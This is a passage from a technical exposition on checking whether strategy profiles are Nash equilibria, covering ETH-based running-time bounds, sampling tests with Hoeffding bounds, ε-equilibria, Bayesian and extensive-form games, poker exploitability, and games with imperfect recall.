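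These make q and r equal, so both are 1/√2, or about 0.707, and p is (3 − √2)/4, or about 0.396. This is the only equilibrium, and none of its probabilities can be written as a ratio of whole numbers.

Any claimed equilibrium of this game with probabilities given as fractions is therefore wrong, though possibly by very little. If p = 0.4 and q = r = 0.7, players 2 and 3 are indifferent and player 1 can gain only 0.006 by always playing safe. A closer approximation, with p = 0.3965 and q = r = 0.707, reduces the largest possible gain to about 0.0001.

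Probabilities can always be rounded to a manageable length if an ε-equilibrium is enough. Schoenebeck and Vadhan cite a theorem that every game with n players and m actions each has an ε-equilibrium in which all probabilities are multiples of 1/k, where k is about n² log(n²m)/ε². For 100 players with two actions each and ε = 0.01, k is about a billion, so each probability needs about 30 bits.

Two-player games can also have equilibria with irrational probabilities, but Ianovski shows that this happens exactly when the game has infinitely many equilibria. For three-player Boolean games, even deciding whether there is an equilibrium with only rational probabilities is NEXP-hard, where NEXP is the exponential-time counterpart of NP.

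### Running time after October 2026

A #P-hardness result doesn't specify how many steps an exact check must take. For more specific lower bounds, researchers often relied on the exponential time hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a formula can be set to true or false so that all its conditions, called clauses, are satisfied. Each clause involves at most three variables. Under the hypothesis, there is a constant c above 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps on some formulas with n variables.

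In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both proved that the hypothesis is false. Their algorithms don't just decide whether a satisfying assignment exists but count all of them, which is the task at the centre of exact equilibrium checking. Anthropic (2026), in *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm works for clauses of any fixed maximum length, and its running time is at most a polynomial times

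2^O(n · log log n / √log n).

The exponent grows more slowly than n, so for every c above 0, the time is below 2ᶜⁿ once n is large enough. The time still grows faster than any power of n.

These algorithms also apply to some circuit games. A standard translation turns a circuit into a 3-SAT formula by adding one variable for each gate. Each input to the circuit fixes the values of all its gates, so the number of satisfying assignments stays the same. If everyone else tosses a fair coin and the number of gates is proportional to the number of players, a checker can compute an expected payoff exactly in subexponential time. If the number of gates grows with the square of the number of players, the formula has so many variables that adding up all 2ⁿ terms directly has a better running-time guarantee.

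The completeness results for circuit games and the hardness result for Boolean games are unaffected because their proofs don't use the hypothesis. Exact counting remains #P-hard. Cook (2026) points out in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that the refutation doesn't settle P versus NP.

Lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis no longer have a proof. One was that finding the largest group of mutual friends among n people takes time exponential in n. Results based on the strong exponential time hypothesis, a stronger assumption that implies the original one, have also lost their proofs. Some of these bounds may still be true, but they would need new proofs.

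Simpler proofs soon followed, including one that Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. OpenAI's algorithm makes no difference to anyone checking an actual game. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the best bound tries every assignment for any formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. For a formula with 100 variables, that means trying all 2¹⁰⁰ assignments.

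## Checking approximately by sampling

An exact check of the majority game with 100 coin tossers may have to detect a gain of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A checker who is willing to ignore such small gains can draw pure profiles at random and average the payoffs instead of counting satisfying assignments, much as a pollster estimates a country's opinion from a few thousand people. The number of draws needed depends mainly on the accuracy required and very little on the number of profiles in the game.

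### The test

The checker draws k pure profiles, each time choosing every player's action independently with the probabilities in the candidate profile x. For each drawn profile s, it computes how much each player i would gain by switching to each action a, which is uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(s). It then averages these gains over the k draws, separately for each player and action, and rejects x if any average exceeds ε/2.

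A player's gain from switching at a single draw can be far from the average gain. Suppose the three players in the first example game toss fair coins and the first draw is TRl. Player 1 would have gained 1 by switching, player 2 would have gained 5, and player 3 would have gained 2. Over many draws, the average gains from the same three switches settle near 0.75, 0.875 and 0.125. Even an exact equilibrium can produce draws at which a player would have gained by switching. In one such equilibrium, player 1 plays B, player 3 plays l and player 2 tosses a coin. Half the draws are BLl, where player 3 would gain 1 by switching to r. The other half are BRl, where player 3 would lose 5 by switching, so the average gain is −2.

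Each draw takes nm payoff calculations, because the checker calculates each player's payoff from all m actions against the others' drawn actions. Computing a gain from two payoffs at the same draw removes noise that doesn't depend on the player's own action. For example, in the earlier game where a circuit adds the same amount to both of a player's payoffs, the gain from choosing 1 instead of 0 is exactly 1/2 at every draw.

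### How many draws

With payoffs between 0 and 1, every gain lies between −1 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, limits how far the average of independent draws is likely to stray from its expected value. For quantities in an interval of width 2, the chance that an average of k draws is off by ε/2 or more is at most

2 · e^(−kε²/8).

The test computes at most nm averages. The chance that at least one of them is off by that much is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, a rule known as the union bound. The rule holds even if the errors are related, which matters here because all the averages come from the same draws. The total chance of error is therefore at most 2nm · e^(−kε²/8). To keep it at or below δ, the checker needs

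k ≥ (8/ε²) · ln(2nm/δ).

For 100 players with 10 actions each, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this is 3,200 · ln(200,000), or about 39,060 draws. The game has 10¹⁰⁰ pure profiles, but the checker calculates only 1,000 payoffs per draw, about 39 million in total. At a millisecond per payoff, that takes about 11 hours on one processor, and the work can be split among many processors. The table shows the effect of changing one quantity at a time.

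| Change | Draws | Payoff calculations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39,060 | 39 million |
| A million players | 68,533 | 685 billion |
| δ of one in a million | 68,533 | 69 million |
| ε = 0.01 | 976,486 | 976 million |
| ε = 0.001 | 97.6 million | 97.6 billion |

Adding players or lowering the chance of error requires few extra draws, because both quantities appear inside the logarithm. Halving ε for greater accuracy quadruples the number of draws.

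### What a pass means

Suppose every average is within ε/2 of its true value. If x is an equilibrium, no true gain is above 0, so no average exceeds ε/2 and the test accepts. If x is not an ε-equilibrium, some true gain is above ε, so its average is above ε/2 and the test rejects. In each of these two cases, the chance of a wrong answer is at most δ. If x is an ε-equilibrium but not an equilibrium, the test may accept or reject.

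For 100 players with 10 actions each, the guarantee against wrong acceptance is much stronger than the one against wrong rejection. The test rejects a true equilibrium if any of up to 1,000 averages is too high, but it accepts a bad profile only if the average for the most profitable deviation is too low. In the example with 39,060 draws, the chance of wrong rejection is at most 0.5%, and the chance of wrong acceptance is at most 1 in 200,000. These guarantees hold only if the claimant fixes the profile before the checker makes the draws. Otherwise the claimant could search for a profile that happens to do well on those draws.

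Often the claim itself is only that a profile is an approximate equilibrium, for instance because the exact probabilities are irrational. A checker who wants to accept every 0.01-equilibrium and reject everything that isn't a 0.05-equilibrium can set the threshold at the midpoint, 0.03. The gap of 0.04 between the two tolerances then replaces ε in the formula, which gives 61,031 draws for the same game.

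### Sampling replaces counting but not searching

The test puts approximate checking in BPP if the players have few enough actions to list. Schoenebeck and Vadhan prove that when each player has two actions, approximate checking is BPP-complete for any fixed tolerance below 1.

Their hardness proof turns any randomized yes-or-no algorithm into a game. Player 1 can take a safe payoff of 3/4 or receive the algorithm's output, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The other players toss coins to supply the algorithm's random bits and get 1 whatever happens. In the claimed equilibrium, player 1 chooses the algorithm's output. If the algorithm is wrong less than a quarter of the time and the right answer is yes, player 1 expects at least 3/4 and has no reason to switch. If the right answer is no, player 1 expects less than 1/4 and can gain more than 1/2 by taking the safe payoff. Even a check that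 tolerates gains of up to 1/2 therefore reveals the right answer.

Membership in BPP depends on ε not being too small. Schoenebeck and Vadhan count 1/ε towards the length of the input, so an algorithm may take time polynomial in 1/ε. A tolerance of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ can be written in about a hundred bits, but the sampling test would need about 10⁶² draws at that tolerance for the majority game with 100 coin tossers. That game has only 2.5 × 10³⁰ pure profiles.

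If BPP equals P, as many complexity theorists expect, a checker who has the payoff circuits could do without randomness, but one who can only look up payoffs one profile at a time would still need it. Hart and Nisan (2013), in *The Query Complexity of Correlated Equilibria*, consider players who play matching pennies in pairs. The only equilibrium is for everyone to toss a fair coin, but changing one player's payoff at a single profile would break it. An exact check therefore has to look at essentially all 2ⁿ profiles, with or without randomness. Even an approximate check can't be done efficiently without randomness, because an adversary could change the payoffs at every profile the checker won't look up, whereas the adversary can't predict which profiles a random sample will include.

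Even if each of 100 players has 2¹⁰⁰ strategies, the formula gives only about 253,500 draws for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, because the number of strategies appears inside the logarithm. That sample is large enough to estimate every deviation's gain to within 0.025, but there are too many deviations to calculate each one's average gain. The checker instead has to search for a strategy that does well against the sample. In a network congestion game, this search is easy because the checker can average each road's delay over the draws and run a route finder. In a circuit game, the search can be as hard as finding an input that satisfies the circuit.

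For circuit games with many players and many strategies, Schoenebeck and Vadhan prove that approximate checking is complete for coNP with a BPP oracle. To refute a claimed equilibrium, someone names a player and a better strategy, and the checker confirms the gain by sampling. The hardness proof again uses a game in which player 1 submits a computation and a guess, but the guess is now whether a circuit outputs 1 on most of its inputs or on few. The game runs the circuit on several sets of coin tosses and penalizes player 1 if the majority result contradicts the guess, instead of using a quadratic penalty.

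| Type of circuit game | Exact check of a mixed profile | Approximate check |
|---|---|---|
| Many players, two actions each | complete for P with a #P oracle | BPP-complete |
| Fixed number of players, many strategies | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Many players, many strategies | complete for coNP with a #P oracle | complete for coNP with a BPP oracle |

### Testing from observed play

In an experiment or a market, an observer usually sees what people do but not the probabilities behind their choices. Babichenko, Barman and Peretz (2013), in *Empirical Distribution of Equilibrium Play and Its Testing Application*, work out how many rounds of play are enough to test for an approximate equilibrium. Their observer records how often each player uses each action, treats these frequencies as the player's mixed strategy, and accepts if the resulting profile is an ε/2-equilibrium. This separates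 equilibria from profiles that are not ε-equilibria, with a chance of error of at most δ, if the number of observed rounds is above

(72/ε²) · (ln(m + 1) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/ε) + ln 24).

For 100 players with 10 actions, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that is about 512,000 rounds.

The proof gets a bound with only a logarithm of n by regrouping the observations, since small errors in 100 players' frequencies could otherwise add up. With k rounds, there are kⁿ ways to pick one observed action for each player, and the profile of frequencies gives each combination equal weight. The proof divides these combinations into groups of k, with no observation appearing twice in a group. If the players randomize independently, each group has the same distribution as k independent draws from the true profile, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it regardless of the number of players.

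An observer who sees complete rounds can also use them directly in the first test, because they are draws from the true profile. This takes only 39,060 rounds and doesn't require estimating any strategies. Babichenko and colleagues use this kind of averaging to test for coarse correlated equilibria, a weaker notion that allows players to coordinate. The test based on frequencies needs only a separate record for each player, but the estimated profile may have 100 players randomizing, so checking it may require more sampling.

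A check by sampling must allow some tolerance, because no finite number of rounds of matching pennies can reliably distinguish a fair coin from one that is biased by an arbitrarily small amount. Frequencies are also misleading if there are many players and few rounds. Suppose 1,000 players play matching pennies in pairs with fair coins, and an observer sees ten rounds. About two players will have shown the same side every time, so it will seem that their partners could have won every round by always showing one side.

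The frequency test's guarantee assumes that rounds are independent draws from the same profile, that the players randomize independently of one another, and that the observer knows the payoffs. Suppose two players of matching pennies both show heads in odd rounds and tails in even ones. Each shows heads half the time, as a fair coin would, so the frequency test accepts. But player 2 loses every round and could win half of them by always showing heads. Averaging gains over the observed rounds would reveal this.

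Mistaken payoffs are harder to detect. Weibull (2000), in *Testing game theory*, argues that experimenters are usually too quick to say that their subjects violate Nash equilibrium. They have only rejected a combination of assumptions about the subjects' preferences, rationality and knowledge. Someone who gives away money in an experiment may be playing a best response if their payoffs include fairness as well as money.

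### What a small ε can hide

The size of ε is meaningful only relative to the payoff scale. *Computing Nash Equilibria* notes that multiplying every payoff by c turns an ε-equilibrium into a cε-equilibrium. When payoffs are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, one rare but very large payoff can therefore make every ordinary gain look negligible. Suppose insurance costs $10, and another player's action causes an uninsured loss of $1,000,000 with probability 1 in 50,000. Going without insurance costs $20 on average, so buying it would gain $10. Payoffs range over $1,000,000, so the rescaled gain is only 0.00001, while a tolerance of 0.05 corresponds to $50,000.

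The test would pass the uninsured player, and about 46% of the time a sample of 39,060 draws would include no accidents. With two players and two actions each, the formula gives about 535 billion draws for ε = 0.00001. Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance of the gains as well as their range, reduces this to about 12 million if the checker knows how rare the accident is.

An ε-equilibrium can also be far from every exact equilibrium. If a player can choose between payoffs of 0.50 and 0.51, always taking 0.50 is a 0.01-equilibrium, although the only exact equilibrium is always to take 0.51. An ε below 0.01 would rule out always taking 0.50, but *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points* (Etessami and Yannakakis, 2010) constructs games in which, for every practical ε, some ε-equilibria are still far from every exact equilibrium.

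Etessami and Yannakakis's games each have four players and only one equilibrium. The first three players' equilibrium probabilities encode the result of squaring 1/2 repeatedly. Ten squarings give 2⁻¹⁰²⁴, which is less than 10⁻³⁰⁸. Player 1 is more likely to play one action than another, but the difference in probability is less than this amount. Player 4 gets a payoff of 1 for matching player 1's action, so in equilibrium player 4 always picks the likelier of the two. Always picking the other one lowers player 4's expected payoff by less than 10⁻³⁰⁸, but it changes that action's probability from 0 to 1, the largest change possible. Etessami and Yannakakis compare this to a physical system that is almost balanced but far from its resting point.

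With three players, an approximate equilibrium can still be at a distance of almost 1 from the nearest exact one. In two-player games, a tolerance with a manageable number of digits guarantees that an exact equilibrium is nearby, but that tolerance can be exponentially small, which is too small to check by sampling. Passing the test is good evidence that nobody has much to gain by deviating, but much weaker evidence about what the players would do in an exact equilibrium.

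The tolerance also applies to each player separately. If each of 100 players can gain 0.04, the profile is a 0.05-equilibrium even though the gains add up to 4. Limiting the total to 1 by setting ε to 1/100 takes 976,486 draws, and in general, limiting the total this way with n players multiplies the number of draws by about n². The players couldn't necessarily gain the total by all switching together, because each gain assumes that everyone else stays put. For example, a hundred commuters could each save time by switching to an empty bridge, but they would jam it if they all switched. Still, if many players act on small gains, play can move far from the profile even though no single player had much reason to deviate.

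### When every action has to be nearly optimal

A player in an ε-equilibrium can use a bad action with small probability. Suppose one action pays 1, another pays 0, and the player uses the second with probability 0.04. The average loss is only 0.04, so the strategy is acceptable when ε is 0.05. In an ε-well-supported equilibrium, every action that a player uses with positive probability must have an expected payoff within ε of the best. The strategy in the example fails this condition for any ε below 1.

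The names are easy to confuse. Aviad Rubinstein's *Computational Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium in Large Games* (2018) uses "ε-Nash equilibrium" for the well-supported kind and "ε-approximate Nash equilibrium" for the ordinary kind. Every well-supported ε-equilibrium is also an ordinary one, but some ordinary ones are not well-supported. The two are the same for pure profiles, because each player uses only one action.

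Sampling can also check the stronger condition. For each player, the checker compares every action the player uses with every alternative, and rejects if an alternative does better by more than ε/2 on average. This takes at most nm² comparisons instead of nm, so 100 players with 10 actions each need 46,428 draws instead of 39,060. Each draw still takes the same number of payoff calculations. The checker has to know the strategies, because an action with a tiny probability may never appear in observed play.

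Removing each player's bad actions can turn an ordinary ε-equilibrium into a well-supported one. In an ε-equilibrium, a player can put a total probability of at most √ε on actions whose payoff is more than √ε below the best, since otherwise the player's average loss would exceed ε. Removing these actions changes each player's strategy only a little, but the changes can add up across all n players, and Rubinstein gives the resulting tolerance as about √ε · n. For 100 players and ε = 0.05, the tolerance is about 22, which is useless when payoffs range from 0 to 1.

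The same loss affects hardness results. According to *Well-Supported versus Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2015), Babichenko proved that finding a well-supported equilibrium can take exponentially many payoff queries, but his bound carried over to ordinary ε-equilibria only for ε of order 1/n.

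## Checking when players have private observations

In a Bayesian game, each player learns some private information, called the player's type, before acting. Suppose five bidders each learn one of 10 possible values and then choose one of 10 bids. Each bidder has 10¹⁰ pure strategies, so there are 10⁵⁰ pure profiles and about 50 billion pure deviations from any one of them. A checker can still rule out every deviation by computing 500 expected payoffs, because a bidder's best bid for one value doesn't depend on what they plan to bid for another.

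### One observation at a time

Let P(v) be the probability that bidder i has value v, and let sᵢ(v) be the bid that bidder i's plan gives for that value. The expected payoff of the plan is

Uᵢ(sᵢ) = Σᵥ P(v) · (expected payoff from bidding sᵢ(v), given value v).

Each term involves only one entry of the plan, so choosing the best bid for each value separately gives the best plan. This requires computing 10 × 10 = 100 expected payoffs per bidder.

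*Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) states the equilibrium condition as a requirement that no player can gain by deviating for any of their types. This matches the ordinary Nash condition if every type has positive probability. A type with zero probability adds nothing to the player's expected payoff, so the ordinary condition allows any action for it.

For example, let the five values be independent and equally likely to be any whole number of dollars from 1 to 10. Bids run from $0 to $9, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, and a lottery settles ties. Suppose the claimed equilibrium is that everyone bids $1 less than their value. Each bidder then faces four other bids, each equally likely to be any of the ten possible amounts, and a bid of b wins with probability ((b + 1)⁵ − b⁵)/50,000. The table compares the claimed bids with the best ones.

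| Value | Claimed bid | Expected profit | Best bid | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | $5 | $0.093 | $5 | $0.093 |
| $7 | $6 | $0.181 | $5 | $0.186 |
| $8 | $7 | $0.319 | $6 | $0.361 |
| $9 | $8 | $0.526 | $7 | $0.638 |
| $10 | $9 | $0.819 | $8 | $1.051 |

The claim is false because a bidder with any value above $6 should bid a dollar less. For values below $6, the claimed bid is the best.

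How far the profile is from equilibrium depends on when we measure the gain from deviating. A bidder who has just learned that their value is $10 can gain about $0.23. Before learning the value, the same bidder can gain about $0.04 on average, because deviating gains nothing at six of the ten values. With a tolerance of $0.05, a checker would accept the profile if the gain is measured before bidders learn their values, but reject it if the gain is measured after. Anyone claiming an approximate equilibrium in a Bayesian game should therefore state which measure they used.

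The checker can still consider the bid for each value separately when the bidders' values are related, as when several companies estimate the oil in the same field. However, each value now needs its own distribution of the other bids, since a high estimate makes high rival estimates more likely. Summing over every combination of the other bidders' values takes 10⁴ terms per expected payoff, or five million terms for the whole check. With 100 bidders, each sum could have 10⁹⁹ terms, and the checker would need one of the shortcuts for expected payoffs described earlier.

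### Working backwards through a game tree

When players move more than once, a tree can represent the game. Each branch is a move by a player or by chance, and each end of the tree has a payoff for every player. A decision point is a set of positions that the player about to move can't tell apart, such as all the positions that differ only in the opponent's cards. A player has perfect recall if they never forget anything they knew or did, which means that all the positions in each of their decision points follow the same sequence of their own earlier decision points and actions.

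With perfect recall, a checker can find a best response by working backwards from the last decisions. Suppose someone claims that the following strategies form an equilibrium in Kuhn's three-card poker. Player 1 always passes at first. If player 2 then bets, player 1 bets in reply with a 3, passes with a 1, and bets a third of the time with a 2. After a pass, player 2 always bets with a 3, bets half the time with a 1, and never bets with a 2. After a bet, player 2 bets with a 3, passes with a 1, and bets a third of the time with a 2.

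Consider player 1 holding a 2. The last decision comes after player 1 has passed and player 2 has bet. Player 2 was equally likely to draw a 1 or a 3, but bets with every 3 and only half of the 1s. The position with a 3 therefore has weight 1/2 × 1 = 1/2, and the position with a 1 has weight 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Betting in reply loses 2 against a 3 and wins 2 against a 1, so its weighted payoff is

−2 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 = −1/2.

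Passing loses 1 in either position, for a weighted payoff of −3/4. Player 1 should bet.

The checker now moves back to the first decision. Passing earns the −1/2 just computed, plus 1/4 from the cases in which player 2 has a 1 and also passes, for a total of −1/4. Betting at once wins 1 against a 1 and loses 2 against a 3, which averages −1/2. The best plan with a 2 is therefore to pass and then always bet in reply. The claimed strategy earns −5/12 with this card, so player 1 can gain 1/6 by switching. The same calculation finds no gain with a 1 or a 3. Player 1 holds a 2 a third of the time, so the total gain is 1/18 and the claim is false.

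If player 2 bet only a third of the time when holding a 1, that position would have weight 1/6. Both of player 1's replies would then have a weighted payoff of −2/3, and the profile would be an equilibrium. A checker who ignored the weights and treated the two cards as equally likely would value a bet at 0 and a pass at −1, and so would wrongly reject the profile.

The weights include the probabilities of chance and of the other players' moves, but not of the deviator's own moves. Those can be left out because, with perfect recall, the deviator made the same earlier moves on the way to every position in a decision point, so they can't make one position more likely than another. Perfect recall also means that the deviator's later decisions can be worked out before the earlier ones.

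The work of checking is proportional to the size of the tree, however many plans there are. Kuhn's game has only 30 possible plays, and a game with n players takes one pass through the tree for each player. But if 100 players each choose one of two actions at the same time, a tree for the game has 2¹⁰⁰ ends, so drawing the tree makes that game no easier to check.

### Sequences instead of plans

A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each complete plan, so it can be very long. The sequence form replaces plans with the sequences of moves that one player can make. Romanovskii described the idea in 1962, and Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel developed it into a practical method in the 1990s.

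For each sequence of a player's moves, the sequence form records a weight, which is the product of the probabilities that the player gives those moves. When player 1 holds a 2 in Kuhn's game, the weights have to satisfy

w(pass) + w(bet) = 1 and w(pass, pass) + w(pass, bet) = w(pass).

In the claimed strategy, w(pass) is 1, w(pass, pass) is 2/3 and w(pass, bet) is 1/3. Each player has 13 weights across all three cards, including the weight for the empty sequence. By comparison, player 1 has 27 reduced plans and player 2 has 64.

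The probability of any play is the product of each player's weight for their moves in it and the probability of its chance moves. With the other players' weights fixed, a player's expected payoff is therefore linear in that player's own weights, so a best response is the solution of a linear program, which maximises a linear function under linear constraints. The backward calculation solves the same problem more directly.

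The saving grows quickly. Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with six cards and two betting rounds, has 288 decision points and more than 10⁸⁶ pure strategies (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015, *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*). Each decision point has at most three actions, so the sequence form needs fewer than 900 weights for both players together.

Any mixed strategy can be described this way if the player has perfect recall. Kuhn proved that such a player can randomise separately at each decision point and still produce the same probability of every outcome, whatever the other players do.

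### Exact checks of poker programs

In two-player limit Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards, five shared cards appear over the course of the hand, and the rules fix the size of each bet. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) gives the size of the game tree as 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states. Bowling and colleagues later gave a lower figure, 3.16 × 10¹⁷. At three billion states a second, visiting every state in the larger count once would take about ten years. Before 2011, nobody had computed how much an opponent could win from a serious program for this game, and researchers ranked programs by playing them against each other.

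Johanson and colleagues made the calculation practical by avoiding repeated work. The opponent can't see the deviator's cards, so the opponent's probability of reaching a position with a given hand is the same whatever the deviator holds. Their program therefore follows only the public events (the bets and the shared cards) and handles all of the deviator's possible hands, up to 1,326, at once. The researchers estimate that this made the calculation about 110 times faster.

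When play ends, comparing every pair of possible hands would take time proportional to the square of the number of hands. Sorting the hands by strength lets the program use running totals instead and correct for pairs of hands that share a card. This made the final comparisons 7.7 times faster. Treating suits as interchangeable where the rules allow it made the tree of public events 21.5 times smaller. The remaining work split into 24,570 independent pieces of about four and a half minutes each, or 76 days on one processor. With 72 processors, it took just over a day.

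The researchers measured exploitability as the average amount a best response wins from a program over the two seats at the table, in thousandths of a big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. A program that always folds loses 750 of these units per game, and a strong professional aims to win at least 50. Seven programs from a 2010 competition had exploitabilities between 135 and 422. Rockhopper, which ranked first, could lose 300 per game to a best response. The least exploitable program did slightly worse than Rockhopper when the two played each other, so a program that beats the available opponents may still leave another opponent a profitable deviation.

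The exact check also revealed a problem with how the researchers built their programs. They simplified the game, for instance by grouping similar hands, and then computed an approximate equilibrium of the simplified game. As the computation continued, the strategy got steadily closer to an equilibrium of that game, but its exploitability in real poker fell at first and then slowly rose. Testing the strategy only in the simplified game would have missed this rise.

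In 2015, Bowling and colleagues used this method to check a much better strategy for the same game and found an exploitability of 0.986 units. They had set a target of 1 by imagining someone who plays a perfect best response for 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. Luck makes the results vary so much from game to game that even after those 61 million games, the player couldn't distinguish an exploitability below 1 from 0 with 95% confidence.

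Finding the strategy took 68.5 days on a cluster of 200 computers, or about 900 years on a single processor core. The 2011 check took 76 processor-days, about one four-thousandth as much computing time, though on different hardware. The check also showed that perfect play is worth between 87.7 and 89.7 units per game to the dealer, because the dealer's strategy guarantees at least the lower amount and the opponent's strategy holds the dealer to at most the higher one.

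### Players who forget

Without perfect recall, the best action at one decision point can depend on what the same player plans at another. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) gives an example based on matching pennies. Bob has to submit his move in advance and confirm it on the day of the game, but by then he has forgotten what he submitted. If the two moves disagree, he loses.

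Suppose Bob wins by matching Alice, who shows heads 90% of the time. He plans to submit tails and then confirm tails, which wins 10% of the time. If he changes only one of these moves, he always loses, so a checker who tests one decision point at a time would find no improvement. But if he changes both, he wins 90% of the time. Bob can therefore gain by deviating alone, so the profile is not an equilibrium.

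This case is still easy to solve because Bob has forgotten only his own action. The checker can find a best response for a Bob who remembers everything, which is to submit heads and then confirm heads. The real Bob can follow this plan even if he doesn't remember submitting heads, since he knows that he planned to. A player who forgets only their own actions has A-loss recall, and Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček (2016) note in *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* that a best response can then be found in polynomial time.

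Forgetting observations is a more serious problem. Suppose a clause is drawn uniformly at random from a 3-SAT formula, and a player must assign values to its three variables, one after another. The player sees only the current variable and forgets the previous ones. The payoff is 1 if the answers satisfy the clause and 0 otherwise. A pure strategy gives each variable one fixed value, and its expected payoff is the share of clauses that those values satisfy.

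With 400 clauses, the tree has only 3,200 ends, so its size doesn't make checking hard. But suppose the player may also decline at the start and take a payoff of 1 − 1/800. Declining is then an equilibrium exactly when no assignment satisfies all 400 clauses, so checking whether it is an equilibrium is coNP-hard. If the player remembered the earlier questions, each answer could depend on them, and working backwards through the same tree would find a best response quickly.

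*Simplifying imperfect recall games* (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2025) shows that changing the order of a player's decisions sometimes produces an equivalent game with A-loss recall. This gives polynomial-time solutions for a wider class of games, but in general the equivalent game can be exponentially larger than the original.

Some players can't even remember whether they have already made a decision. In a standard example, a driver passes two exits that look the same. Leaving at the first pays 0, leaving at the second pays 4, and driving past both pays 1. A driver who always leaves gets 0, and one who never leaves gets 1. If the driver instead leaves with probability p at each exit, the expected payoff is

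4p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = (1 − p)(1 + 3p),

which is highest at p = 1/3, where it equals 4/3. No pure strategy does as well, and neither does any mixture of pure strategies chosen before the trip. The rule that only pure deviations need checking fails here because the driver's own probability enters the payoff twice, so the payoff is no longer linear in it. A checker who tested only pure deviations would wrongly accept never leaving as a best response.

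The driver's problem is called absent-mindedness, and it is the only kind of forgetting that breaks the rule. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) notes that a decision problem without it always has an optimal pure strategy. Other kinds of forgetting can still cause problems when players randomise. If Bob tosses a fair coin before each of his two moves, the moves disagree half the time, but if he tosses one coin before the game and uses the result for both, they always agree. Only the second strategy can be part of an equilibrium in which Alice plays by tossing a fair coin. Fox and colleagues show that Bob's game has no equilibrium if the rules allow only separate tosses.

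Their paper also gives exact complexity results for multi-agent influence diagrams, which describe a game as a network of chance events, decisions and payoffs. Links in the network show which events affect others and what each player sees before a decision. Checking an equilibrium in these games is complete for coNP with a PP oracle, where PP is the class of problems that ask whether more than half of the possible random outcomes give a certain result. A PP oracle gives the same computational power here as a #P oracle, so the problem is in the same class as checking an equilibrium in circuit games with many players and many strategies, and is also complete for it.

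The check is again hard for two reasons: it requires searching for a deviation and calculating that deviation's expected payoff. If the network has bounded treewidth, meaning roughly that it is close to a tree, the calculation takes polynomial time, but the check is still coNP-complete because of the search. In general networks, the check is just as hard when restricted to a class of games that always have a pure equilibrium.

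### Hidden states and long games

Checking a player with perfect recall can also be hard if the game has a short description but a very large tree. Suppose the game moves among 50 states, and tables give the probability of each change of state and each observation. If the other players follow simple fixed rules, the checker can treat them as part of the environment. The deviator then faces a Markov decision process, a problem of choosing actions over time as the state changes.

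Suppose a game has 50 states and lasts 40 rounds, and the deviator has two actions in each round. If the deviator sees the state, there are 50 × 40 = 2,000 combinations of state and round, and working backwards through them takes very little time. If the deviator sees only one of two noisy signals after each round, a plan has to specify an action after every possible sequence of signals. There are about 1.1 trillion of these sequences, although the tables that describe the game contain only a few thousand numbers.

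Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that finding the best policy is P-complete when the player sees the state and PSPACE-complete when part of it is hidden. PSPACE contains the problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes, and it includes NP, coNP and the whole polynomial hierarchy. Now suppose the player can take a known payoff at the start instead of playing on. Taking it is a best response exactly when no policy for playing on earns more, so checking a best response is also PSPACE-hard when part of the state is hidden.

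The deviator can summarise a history of signals as a belief, which gives the current probability of each state, but different histories can lead to different beliefs. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) therefore describes a belief as summarising the exponential space of histories "without shrinking" it.

Without any observations, the problem is only NP-complete. A plan for 40 rounds is then a list of 40 actions. Anyone can compute its expected payoff by updating the probabilities of the 50 states after each action, so a profitable deviation is again a short proof that a claimed equilibrium is false.

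When players have observations, a claimed equilibrium can fail the Nash test because of a profitable deviation that is too complicated for any player to use in practice. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also show that, most likely, no amount of preparation would let a player carry out an optimal policy efficiently.

A checker might consider only deviations with a short description, which makes the check somewhat easier. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* proves that finding the best such policy is complete for NP with a PP oracle, which lies within PSPACE. But calculating the expected payoff of even one short policy is PP-complete, so the checker may have trouble computing the claimed strategy's own payoff.

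### Teams that can't share what they see

A single player in the model is sometimes a team whose members see different things, such as two robots or a pair of bridge partners. A deviation by this player may change all the members' plans together, which is harder to rule out than changes by one member at a time.

A team whose members can't share information has the same problem as one player who forgets it. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this equivalence throughout. In Bob's game, suppose two colleagues who can't communicate make Bob's two moves. If each counts as a separate player, the plan of tails and tails is a best response for both, because changing only one move makes the team lose. If they count as one player, they can change both moves, so the plan is no longer a best response.

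How hard the check is depends on how much information separates the members. Carminati and colleagues measure this with a number k and represent a team's strategies in a structure whose size is at most proportional to

(number of positions in the tree) × (b + 1)ᵏ⁺¹,

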